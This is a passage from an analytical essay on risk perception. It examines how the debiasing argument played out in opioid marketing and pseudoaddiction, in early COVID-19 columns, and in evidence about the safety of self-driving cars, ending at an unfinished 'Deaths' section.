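Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people take opioids for back pain and 10 of them are addicted. Eight of those 10 ask for early refills, and so do 18 of the other 90, because their doses are too low. Someone who asks early then has an 8 in 26 chance of being addicted, or about 31%. Defenders of pseudoaddiction are right that most of these patients are simply in pain. But the request still triples the probability of addiction, from 10% to 31%, so a doctor who ignores it is ignoring useful evidence.

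Supporters of the concept proposed testing for it by raising the dose and seeing whether the behaviour stopped. The 18 undertreated patients would stop asking because their pain had eased. The eight addicted patients would probably stop too, at least for a while, because they had more of the drug. The chance of addiction among the 26 would still be 31%, and eight addicted people would be on a higher dose. Greene and Chambers make the same objection without the numbers. Another proposal, from 2003, used the same diagnostic criteria for both conditions and told them apart by whether the patient was seeking pain relief, which overlooks patients who are both in pain and addicted.

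Greene and Chambers found 224 articles that mentioned pseudoaddiction, and none had tested whether doctors could distinguish it from addiction. Only 18 did more than repeat the idea. Twelve of those supported it, including all four that disclosed drug-company funding, and the other six doubted it or treated it as a social label. By 2011 the psychologist Steven Passik, one of the supporters, had conceded that doctors were using the term far more broadly than its inventors intended.

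### Selling OxyContin

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. To sell it for ordinary chronic pain, the company had to overcome doctors' fear of addiction, and it could use an existing argument that this fear was mistaken.

*The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (Van Zee, 2009) reports that Purdue held more than 40 conferences at resorts in Florida, Arizona and California between 1996 and 2001, and that more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses attended at the company's expense. Purdue trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was "less than one percent". It spent $200 million on promotion in 2001. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002.

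In January 2001 Purdue began sending doctors a letter claiming that people had "greatly exaggerated" the risk of addiction. It cited Porter and Jick's data as a survey of more than 11,000 opioid patients, "taken over several years", that had found only four cases. A doctor reading that phrase would naturally think the patients had taken opioids for years, but the researchers had taken years to collect the records. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar template for the sales force, found among documents from lawsuits. The paper traces 15 scientific articles through 3,666 such documents, where companies and others used them to support five inaccurate claims, including that addiction was rare, that patients who seemed addicted might need more opioids, and that no dose was too high.

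Purdue also cited a 1977 study of headache patients. In that study, about one in five of the patients who regularly took opioids or painkillers mixed with barbiturates (13 of 62) were dependent on them or abusing them. Seymour Diamond, who co-wrote the study, told the *New York Times* in 2003 that Purdue's account "distorts the picture".

The diagnosis also reached doctors from sources that looked independent. Catan and Perez report that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published a Purdue-sponsored guide stating that some clinicians had "inaccurate and exaggerated concerns" about addiction. In 2004 the Federation of State Medical Boards urged its members to punish doctors who undertreated pain. Haddox, who had helped invent pseudoaddiction and was by then a Purdue executive, worked on the policy. Purdue replied that the federation had recruited him and that he had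 no undue influence. The federation told the newspaper that it had received nearly $2 million from opioid makers since 1997.

Other companies used the same vocabulary. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) quotes the record of a November 2001 meeting between Janssen, which sold a fentanyl patch, and its medical advisers. Newspapers had begun to report that people were abusing OxyContin, and the record includes the line "Opiophobia has increased as a result", which treats accurate news of a danger as the cause of a phobia. When Janssen asked whether it should discuss the abuse potential of its own patch, the advisers unanimously answered no.

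Some journalists also doubted the news coverage. Slate's *The Accidental Addict* (2004) accused the *Orlando Sentinel* of running misleading stories, and noted that about 90% of the overdose deaths in question involved OxyContin together with alcohol or other drugs. The correction was fair, because some coverage had blamed OxyContin alone. But opioids and alcohol both slow breathing, so a person who died from the combination might well have survived the alcohol alone.

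The Food and Drug Administration allowed OxyContin's first label to describe addiction as "very rare" when doctors used opioids properly for pain. The label also suggested that slow absorption made the drug less attractive to abusers, although crushing the tablet defeated the slow release. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, it was already known in 1996 that crushing released 68% of the oxycodone. In July 2001, after millions of people had taken the drug, the label changed to state that no data were available to establish the true rate of addiction in chronic pain patients.

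In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and admitted that employees had promoted it as less addictive than other painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. The company and three executives, who pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, paid about $634 million. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep its pills from being diverted to illegal users, and paying kickbacks to doctors and to a medical records company whose software prompted doctors to prescribe opioids.

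The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, denied wrongdoing and was not part of either plea. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the family from claimants' lawsuits without their consent. A federal judge approved a replacement plan in November 2025. Under it, the Sacklers will pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million.

### Where caution survived

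When Purdue launched OxyContin, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to prescribe the strongest opioids on triplicate forms, one copy of which went to the state. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* draws on internal Purdue research in which doctors complained that the forms were a hassle and worried about government oversight. The forms reinforced the caution that Purdue wanted to remove.

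In a 2022 paper, Abby Alpert and colleagues compared the five triplicate states with the rest. In the years after OxyContin's launch, companies distributed about half as much of it per person in the triplicate states. Before 1996 those states had higher overdose death rates than the others. Soon afterwards they had lower rates, and their deaths grew more slowly for the next two decades. The five states differ from the others in many ways, but lasting differences can't easily explain why the ranking flipped just after OxyContin arrived. This is better evidence about doctors' caution than any citation count, and it suggests that the caution saved lives.

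The table's figures are from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and are rounded to the nearest hundred. The columns do not add up to the total because one death can involve several drugs and some death certificates do not list the opioid.

| Year | Prescription opioids | Heroin | Synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl | All opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
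| 1999 | 3,400 | 2,000 | 700 | 8,100 |
| 2017 | 17,000 | 15,500 | 28,500 | 47,600 |
| 2023 | 13,000 | 4,000 | 72,800 | 79,400 |

In 2024, US opioid overdose deaths fell to roughly 55,000, of which about 48,000 involved synthetic opioids. So most Americans who now die of opioids die from illegal fentanyl, and prescribers should not be blamed for all of these deaths. Many of the prescription opioid deaths in 2023 also involved fentanyl.

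The two epidemics are connected, but how strong the link looks depends on the direction in which it is measured. In surveys from 2002 to 2011, Pradip Muhuri and colleagues found that about 80% of people who had recently started heroin had earlier misused prescription painkillers, while fewer than 4% of those who misused painkillers started heroin within five years. A critic who quoted only the first figure would exaggerate the danger to a typical patient, much as Purdue understated it by quoting four cases in 11,882.

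### The correction went too far for some patients

In a 2010 videotaped interview with a fellow doctor, which Catan and Perez reviewed, Portenoy said he had given "innumerable lectures" about addiction that weren't true. When he spoke to the two reporters in 2012, he also warned against overcorrecting. His mother, then 82, had taken hydrocodone for arthritis for 15 years, and he feared strict rules would leave people like her in chronic pain.

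In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to be careful about raising doses above the equivalent of 50 mg of morphine a day, and to avoid going above 90 mg or justify the decision. The guideline was voluntary and addressed mainly to family doctors, but insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures turned its thresholds into limits. Some doctors cut the doses of patients who had been stable for years, or stopped treating them. In 2019 the FDA warned that sudden cuts had led to serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and the people who wrote the guideline complained that it was being misapplied.

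In 2021, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues studied the harms of dose reduction using the records of 113,618 patients on stable, high, long-term doses of opioids. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 for the others, and about twice as many mental health crises. Some doctors may have cut the dose because they had already seen signs of trouble, so the reduction probably did not cause all of the difference. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a lower dose is always safer.

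The case for starting opioids for chronic pain has meanwhile weakened for a different reason. Erin Krebs and colleagues randomly assigned 240 patients with back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee to opioids or other painkillers. After a year, the opioid group functioned no better and reported slightly more pain. The trial enrolled only people who were not already on long-term opioids, so it gives doctors a reason not to start such patients on opioids but little guidance about someone like Portenoy's mother.

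In November 2022 the CDC replaced its guideline with one that has no numerical dose ceiling. The CDC warns against using the new recommendations as inflexible standards, and advises doctors to weigh the risks of reducing a dose as well as those of continuing it. The recommendations do not apply to pain from cancer or sickle cell disease, or to care at the end of life.

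## COVID-19 in early 2020: fear explained as probability neglect

A virus is not a technology, but the first weeks of COVID-19 tested the debiasing argument more directly than most technologies have. Between 1 February and 12 March 2020, four well-known writers on risk and psychology published columns attributing much of the fear of the new coronavirus to errors of judgement. They wrote before anyone knew how the outbreak would end, and readers could compare the columns with events within weeks, whereas that comparison took decades in the disputes over reactors and opioids.

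### Four columns in six weeks

David Ropeik, a risk communication consultant who had taught at Harvard, published *The cognitive biases that make coronavirus seem scarier than it is* in the Anchorage Daily News on 1 February. He attributed the fear partly to availability, since readers easily remembered SARS, Ebola and Zika. He added that people fear what is new and beyond their control, and that they focus on whatever everyone else is focusing on. He also blamed "representativeness bias", the habit of judging a thing by how well it fits a familiar pattern, since this virus resembled the pandemic that experts had long predicted. He wrote that flu was far more infectious and deadly, but granted that nobody knew whether this was "The Big One" and that worrying too little can also be dangerous.

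It is odd to call the resemblance a bias. Experts had warned that the next pandemic would probably start when a virus jumped from animals to people, perhaps in east Asia, and this virus seemed to have done that. Most such viruses never cause a pandemic, but the match raised the odds that this one would, so readers who took it into account were using evidence.

Ten days later the psychologist David DeSteno published *How Fear Distorts Our Thinking About the Coronavirus* in the New York Times. In his experiments, people he had made angry with a magazine article expected more car dealers to cheat their customers, and people he had made sad expected more pets to be put down. He argued that fear works the same way. Doctors had confirmed the virus in only 12 people in the United States, while flu had killed as many as 25,000 there in a few months. DeSteno accepted that quarantines can make sense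 when a threat is real and the data are accurate, but he thought the facts did not yet justify them. He wanted readers to trust experts rather than think harder about the virus, because extra thought had made the bias worse in his experiments.

The count of 12 was a poor guide to how many people had the virus. American laboratories were then testing almost only people who had recently been in China or close to a known case. In April, officials tested tissue from a California woman who had died on 6 February and found that she had been infected with COVID-19.

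*Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (2020), by the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, recounts that two days after DeSteno's column the same newspaper quoted Paul Slovic, of the Oregon group that had studied dread. Slovic said that feelings "don't do arithmetic very well", and that people were dwelling on the deaths and overlooking the 98% or so who recovered. But a 2% death rate would be about twenty times that of seasonal flu, so doing the arithmetic would have given people more reason to worry.

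Sunstein's Bloomberg Opinion column came out on 28 February, when the world had more than 83,000 confirmed cases. He began by admitting that "no one can specify the magnitude of the threat", but said that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the disease, even if they were travelling to Italy. He expected many to cancel holidays or refuse to fly without adequate reason. He wanted officials in cities with one or a few cases to tell residents that they were probably more likely to catch flu or strep throat.

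In a short reply in UnHerd, a critic asked how Sunstein could call the fear exaggerated if nobody could specify the threat. The objection is good but not quite decisive, because someone who knows an upper limit can tell that a guess is too high without knowing the right number. Sunstein gave no upper limit for the epidemic, however. He had a better case about a reader's chance of catching the virus that week, which was tiny.

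Sunstein's forecast was also conditional. He wrote that "unless the disease is contained in the near future", it would cause far more fear and economic disruption than the actual risk warranted. But if containment failed, the actual risk would be far larger, so he was predicting excessive fear in the case where great fear would be most justified.

The last of the four was Gigerenzer's *Why what does not kill us makes us panic*, published on 12 March, the day after Italy announced its 827th death and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Gigerenzer had criticised other researchers for seeing biases where there are none. In this column he gave COVID-19, terrorism and the 2009 swine flu as examples of dread. The British government had warned that swine flu might kill as many as 65,000 citizens, and it killed fewer than 500. Gigerenzer conceded more than the others, writing that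 nobody could calculate the risks with confidence and that only hindsight would show whether people had overreacted or underreacted. But he spent nearly the whole column on overreaction.

### What researchers knew in January and February

On 23 January, when there were just over 500 confirmed cases, the London policy institute Chatham House advised that concern was appropriate because so little was known about the virus (*New Coronavirus Outbreak*, 2020). About five days later, Haseltine's *What Makes This Coronavirus Different* (2020) gave the count as more than 4,500 cases and about 100 deaths. By early February there were more than 24,000 cases in 25 countries and over 490 deaths, according to an article that the doctor Krutika Kuppalli co-wrote. Some of that rise came from laboratories catching up with old cases.

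Deaths were about 2% of confirmed cases. This made the disease look deadlier than it was because doctors were missing many mild cases, but also milder because some confirmed patients would die later. Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated in January that each infected person in Wuhan passed the virus to 2.6 others on average, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.5. At 2.6, an unchecked epidemic keeps growing until about 60% of people are immune. If 60% of Americans had caught the virus and 1% of them had died, there would have been about two million deaths.

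On 26 January, three specialists in complex systems and risk, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, gave a much stronger warning in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They argued that early estimates of spread tend to be too low, because a few people infect very many others and a small sample is likely to miss them. They thought estimates of the death rate were also too low, because deaths lag behind cases. Since the main uncertainties could make things much worse, they wanted governments to restrict travel at once, before anyone knew the true figures. They warned officials not to treat respect for uncertainty as "paranoia".

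They were right about spread but only half right about deaths. The lag between cases and deaths made early fatality estimates too low, but missed mild cases made them too high by a larger amount. They also overstated the stakes. They wrote that failing to restrict movement would "eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one, but gave no estimate of how likely that was.

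Others objected to the calming message before the outcome was known. On 22 February, the blogger aelkus argued in *The Only Thing They (Don't) Fear* (2020) that comparisons with flu were inappropriate for a new virus with an uncertain course. On 25 February, three days before Sunstein's column appeared, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters that the virus would eventually spread within the United States and might severely disrupt daily life.

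### A thousandfold in a month

Comparisons with flu were wrong mainly because they set a total against a count that was still growing. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, a 1,024-fold increase.

In a city much like the one Sunstein described, with 200,000 people and four infections, a given resident has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being infected. If the total number of cases doubles every three days, about 4,100 people will have caught the virus after a month, or 1 in 49. An official who told residents on the first day that their risk was lower than their risk of flu would be correct, but the statement would be nearly useless to anyone planning for the next month.

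The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In late January, researchers published estimates of six or seven days for Wuhan. If cases doubled every six days, the city would have about 130 cases after a month, or 1 in 1,600 residents, and would reach the thousandfold rise after two months. American figures turned out closer to the faster rate. Confirmed cases rose from the 12 in DeSteno's column to 33,404 on 22 March, doubling every 3.6 days on average, though some of the increase came from wider testing.

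Deaths are an even later signal than cases. Suppose 1 infected person in 100 dies, about three weeks after catching the virus. A city's first death then suggests that about 100 people had the virus three weeks earlier. If infections have doubled every three days since, there are now about 12,800.

Growth like this can stop. SARS, a related virus, spread at a similar rate in 2003, but health officials contained it after about 8,000 cases because people mostly passed it on when they were visibly ill. Norman and his co-authors listed whether people without symptoms could spread the new virus as an open question. A reader could reasonably have hoped that it would behave like SARS, and new cases in China did fall in late February. But China achieved this by confining tens of millions of people to their homes, so its success was not a good argument against precautions.

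Sunstein's focus on personal risk also left out the risk to other people. A healthy young woman who cancelled a trip in early March reduced her own risk very little, but she reduced the chance of starting a chain of infections that might reach someone much frailer. Sunstein's earlier distinction between one person's risk and a regulator's would have accounted for this.

### Sunstein's second column

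On 26 March Sunstein published *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*. President Trump had suggested reopening the country by Easter, and Sunstein called that reckless. He relied on an estimate by the economists Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, which gives a benefit of $17 trillion. Because many of the people saved would be old, Greenstone and Nigam cut this to about $8 trillion. A team at the University of Wyoming allowed for the economic costs of stricter measures and still found a net benefit of about $5 trillion, although a very slow recovery could eliminate it.

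As Ritchie noted, Sunstein did not mention in his March column the one he had written four weeks before. The two columns do not flatly contradict each other, since the first is mostly about personal risk in February and the second about national policy in March. But in February he had predicted that an uncontained disease would lead to more economic disruption than the risk justified, and in March he defended enormous disruption on the grounds that the disease was not contained. He changed his mind because he now had estimates of the deaths, not because psychologists had learned anything new about probability neglect.

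He could have made a rough version of the calculation in February. Even a 10% chance that the virus would kill a million Americans would have meant an expected loss of 100,000 deaths, four times the flu toll that DeSteno cited. To consider flu the greater threat, a reader would have had to put the chance of a million deaths below 2.5%. None of the four columnists gave a probability or a reason to think the chance was that low.

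In June 2020, the economist Arkadiusz Sieroń argued in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* that Sunstein had no justification for applying probability neglect to the pandemic. He suggested that people who played down the threat might have had a bias of their own, exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Joris Lammers and colleagues found some evidence for this in March 2020. Americans tended to picture the spread as a straight line, and correcting the mistake increased support for social distancing.

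Sieroń's diagnosis is better grounded than Sunstein's, because accusing someone of misjudging exponential growth requires evidence that something is growing exponentially, and the case counts provided it. It still doesn't fit everyone who was calm, since a person could calculate the growth correctly and expect officials to contain the virus as they had contained SARS. The pandemic doesn't refute probability neglect as a tendency, but it shows that Sunstein was wrong to assume the probability was low.

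### What people expected

Sunstein wrote that people had "an exaggerated sense of their own personal risk". That claim can be checked against a survey taken the same week. *Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions During Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Geldsetzer, 2020) reports answers from 2,986 Americans and 2,988 Britons, collected between 23 February and 2 March. In the survey, 61% of the Americans and 72% of the Britons expected no more than 500 deaths from COVID-19 in their own country by the end of the year. The United States recorded more than 330,000 deaths by then, and Britain about 75,000.

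The same people overestimated how deadly the disease was for those who caught it. The median American guess was that 5% of infected people die, and 54% of Americans thought children were at especially high risk. About a quarter thought it prudent to avoid Chinese restaurants. Avoiding them protected nobody and hurt the owners, as Gigerenzer and DeSteno had feared.

These answers don't rule out probability neglect, which can go along with a low estimate. The respondents had also signed up for online research and were better educated than average. But someone who expects 500 deaths in a country of 330 million is not overestimating her chance of dying. Most people seem to have overestimated how bad the disease was for each patient and greatly underestimated how likely it was to spread.

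Beliefs about the risk shifted within two weeks. *Know your epidemic, know your response* reports that between 10 and 16 March, Americans put their chance of dying if infected at 14% on average, roughly ten times the usual estimates. Answers varied widely, and nearly a quarter said the chance was zero. In *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, a fairly young American sample rated their risk of infection at 43 on a scale from 0 to 100, while news reports suggested that up to 80% of people might catch the virus.

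Many people in Britain still expected a small epidemic. Cheese and Coulton (2021), in *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 823 people between 18 and 20 March 2020, and 61% predicted fewer than 10,000 British deaths in total. Britain passed that number about three weeks later. About half of the 99 doctors and nurses in the sample also predicted fewer than 10,000. Participants passed the questionnaire on to one another, so the sample wasn't representative of the country.

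The best comparison of experts with the public is *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, which Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter published in 2021. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four statistics for the end of the year. For each prediction, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The last two columns show how often the ranges did.

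| Figure for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges | Public's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in Britain | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, Britain | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

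The experts did better on every question. As in February, the public estimated far too few infections and far too high a death rate among the infected, and these errors partly cancelled out in their estimates of deaths. Being good with numbers helped only a little. Of the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, 16% gave a range that contained the actual number of deaths.

Experts were overconfident too. A well-calibrated group would have had about 75% in every cell of the table, but the experts were below 60% throughout. Some of this is excusable, because deaths by December depended on decisions governments had not yet made. The outcomes for infections and death rates are themselves estimates.

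DeSteno had told readers to trust experts, which was good advice if they chose the right ones. *The limits of expert judgment*, on the Living Library's website, summarises two studies in which social scientists forecast how society would change during the pandemic's first year. Their forecasts were generally no more accurate than the public's, and often less accurate than those of simple statistical models.

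Some officials may also have misjudged the public. David Halpern, who ran the British government's former "Nudge Unit", was among those who supported introducing restrictions gradually so that people would not tire of them. In April, *The two psychologies and Coronavirus* (Reicher, Drury and Stott, 2020) criticised the kind of psychology that sees people as "fragile rationalists" who handle risk badly and are likely to crack under pressure. Nobody has shown how much such ideas, or the four columns, delayed action.

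### Too much fear for the young

A debiasing argument could fairly correct some fears from later in 2020. *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States* (Ladapo, Rothwell and Ramirez, 2021) used surveys that Gallup ran with the investment company Franklin Templeton. In the summer of 2020, Americans estimated that people under 55 accounted for 43% of COVID-19 deaths, when the true share was 7%. In November they thought that 25% of hospital patients with the disease died, when about 12% did.

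The question about age somewhat exaggerates the error. It asked people to divide all deaths among six age groups, four of which were under 55, so someone who knew nothing and split them evenly would have assigned 67% of deaths to those four, much as the Oregon students guessed too high for botulism. But the misconception was common, and *The new normal* found that samples from 2021 and 2022 still overestimated the harm to children and to healthy people under 65.

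People who overestimated the share of deaths among the young were about 8 percentage points more likely to report little or no contact with anyone outside their household. Isolation may have made some of them more fearful, so the misjudgement may not have caused the whole difference. Other people underestimated the danger. In September 2020, 41% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats believed that flu had killed more people that year than COVID-19, according to Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors*.

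By the summer of 2020 the CDC had counted deaths by age, so a critic could use the figures to show a frightened 25-year-old that she was overestimating her own danger. In February nobody had comparable figures for the size of the epidemic.

### Judging a forecast before the outcome

The pandemic's high death toll does not by itself show that the columnists reasoned badly. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has not blundered if it rains. People who called the fear of swine flu exaggerated in 2009 turned out to be right about Britain, but some of them may just have been lucky. We should judge the columnists by what someone could reasonably have concluded on the day they wrote.

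The columnists' best evidence was the record of earlier alarms. Between them, Ropeik and Gigerenzer named West Nile virus, SARS, Ebola, Zika and swine flu, none of which had caused a catastrophe in a rich country. But five outbreaks are too few to rule out a 10% risk of catastrophe, which would have been enough to make the new virus a greater threat than flu. If each outbreak had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming catastrophic, all five would pass without a catastrophe 59% of the time.

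By this standard, Ropeik was wrong to say on 1 February that flu was more infectious and deadly than the new virus. Flu had killed more Americans so far, but the estimates available then suggested the opposite of his claim. DeSteno relied on a case count from when testing had barely begun. Sunstein and Gigerenzer had less excuse, since the virus was spreading in Italy by late February and the whole country was under lockdown by 12 March.

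Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb's advice on COVID-19 looks very good in hindsight. But their rule would have called for similar restrictions at the start of the swine flu pandemic, and one success can't show whether a rule that triggers so often does more good than harm. They also gave no probability, so nobody can check their calibration.

Some forecasters did give probabilities. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports weekly surveys of American infectious disease modellers, starting in mid-February. In the first four surveys, their forecasts of the following weekend's case count were on average 51% too low. But on 16 March, four days after Gigerenzer's column, their combined forecast gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year. They made their uncertainty explicit with a 90% range that started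 at 6,000 deaths and included the 336,802 that followed.

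## Self-driving cars: a claim made before the data existed

Readers could check the coronavirus columns against events within weeks, but the same check for self-driving cars has taken most of a decade because fatal crashes are rare per mile and the first fleets were tiny. In the meantime, psychologists and car companies were telling the public that much of its fear was a bias.

A fully self-driving car does all the driving within a set area, with nobody at the wheel. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot also steer and brake, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. People on both sides of the dispute have often mixed up the two.

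### Blaming the headlines

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) suggested in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that the biggest obstacles to the cars might be psychological, not technological. They cited a survey in which 78% of Americans said they were afraid to ride in one. Every major news organisation had covered the first death in a Tesla using Autopilot, in May 2016, and none of the 40,200 other American road deaths that year got such attention. The researchers expected coverage like this to make people overestimate the danger, through the availability heuristic.

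Shariff and colleagues also expected "algorithm aversion" to make the fear worse. The term comes from experiments, published by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, in which people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, errors included, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though it forecast better than humans. Shariff and colleagues advised politicians to resist the public's fears of low-probability risks and, if they had to act, to offer "fear placebos", low-cost and visible gestures that calm people without holding the cars back. They wrote that every day of delay was another day on which human drivers would kill people.

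Company executives put it more bluntly. In October 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that if their negative articles put people off autonomous vehicles, they were "killing people". In 2018 he complained that a Tesla crash that broke someone's ankle was front-page news while some 40,000 road deaths a year got almost no coverage. In July 2023 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers".

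Human drivers kill about 40,000 Americans a year, but that figure doesn't show that a machine would kill fewer. Dietvorst could call his participants' distrust a mistake because he had measured how accurate the model and the humans were on the same task. As of 2017, nobody had done that for self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues assumed the cars had "safety advantages over human drivers," and their main example of an overreaction was a crash in a car that wasn't self-driving.

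### How many miles it takes

A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, had worked out in *Driving to Safety* how much driving it would take to establish that advantage. They started from the death rate with human drivers, which in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars is exactly as deadly as human drivers. The chance that it gets through one mile without a death is 1 minus that rate, and the chance that it gets through *n* miles is the same number multiplied by itself *n* times. For a rate this small, the result is very nearly *e* to the power of minus (rate × *n*). To say with 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, it has to have driven so far without a death that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would manage it only 5% of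 the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Testing stronger claims takes far more miles. Testing claims about injuries takes fewer, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

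| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no deaths (or injuries) at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the largest programme, Google's, had driven about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would have an 87% chance, so Google's record was almost no evidence of how deadly its cars were.

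Tesla's data were not much better. After the 2016 death, the company said it was the first in just over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, while Americans in general had one death every 94 million miles. A single death over that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one-fiftieth of the national rate to four times it. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and they were supposed to be supervising it.

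A self-driving car first killed a pedestrian in March 2018, six months after Shariff and colleagues predicted an outsized reaction to such a death. An Uber test car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Afterward, the American Automobile Association found that 73% of drivers were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier.

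That looks like availability bias, but the crash was also evidence. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of killing anyone over that distance. One death can't establish a rate, and it was weak evidence about other companies' cars. Still, it was a reason to be more wary of Uber's cars, regardless of how vivid the story was.

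Waiting for proof also leads to more deaths if the cars are safer. Kalra later made this case herself. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes modelling from 2017 in which releasing cars only slightly safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones, partly because cars improve faster when they drive more. This is the best argument for early release, but it assumes that the cars are already at least a little safer than people, which nobody knew in 2017.

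### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, which opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the same comparison, they had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death instead of 58, a reduction of 95%.

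Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that federal rules require it to file. Its figures for human drivers come from police records in the counties where its cars drive. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Waymo staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently one covering 56.7 million miles.

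A company has an interest in such a result, so the more useful study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of them to the police, and that the rest were mostly scrapes a human driver would have ignored. Counting only the reportable crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars therefore had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They were especially unlikely to run into the back of another vehicle.

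The two analyses give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate about 1.3. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Another part comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense city. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than human drivers with either benchmark. Even Waymo's broad count of injury crashes in all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, is 55% below the lower IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.49.

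Some of the reduction comes from empty cars. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

Insurance claims offer a further check because injured people, not the company, file them. In a study with Waymo covering about 25 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models.

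Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average human driver does not make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A sober and careful driver gains less from switching than 82% suggests. (Most people think they are better drivers than average, so many of those who make this objection will be wrong about themselves.)

These studies make it hard to argue that a Waymo on a city street is more likely to hurt someone than a human driver is. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, responded to the IIHS study with an argument close to Musk's. According to GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he said that people had expected the cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" what human drivers do. Unlike Musk in 2016, Adkins had a measured crash rate for the cars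 he was defending.

### Deaths

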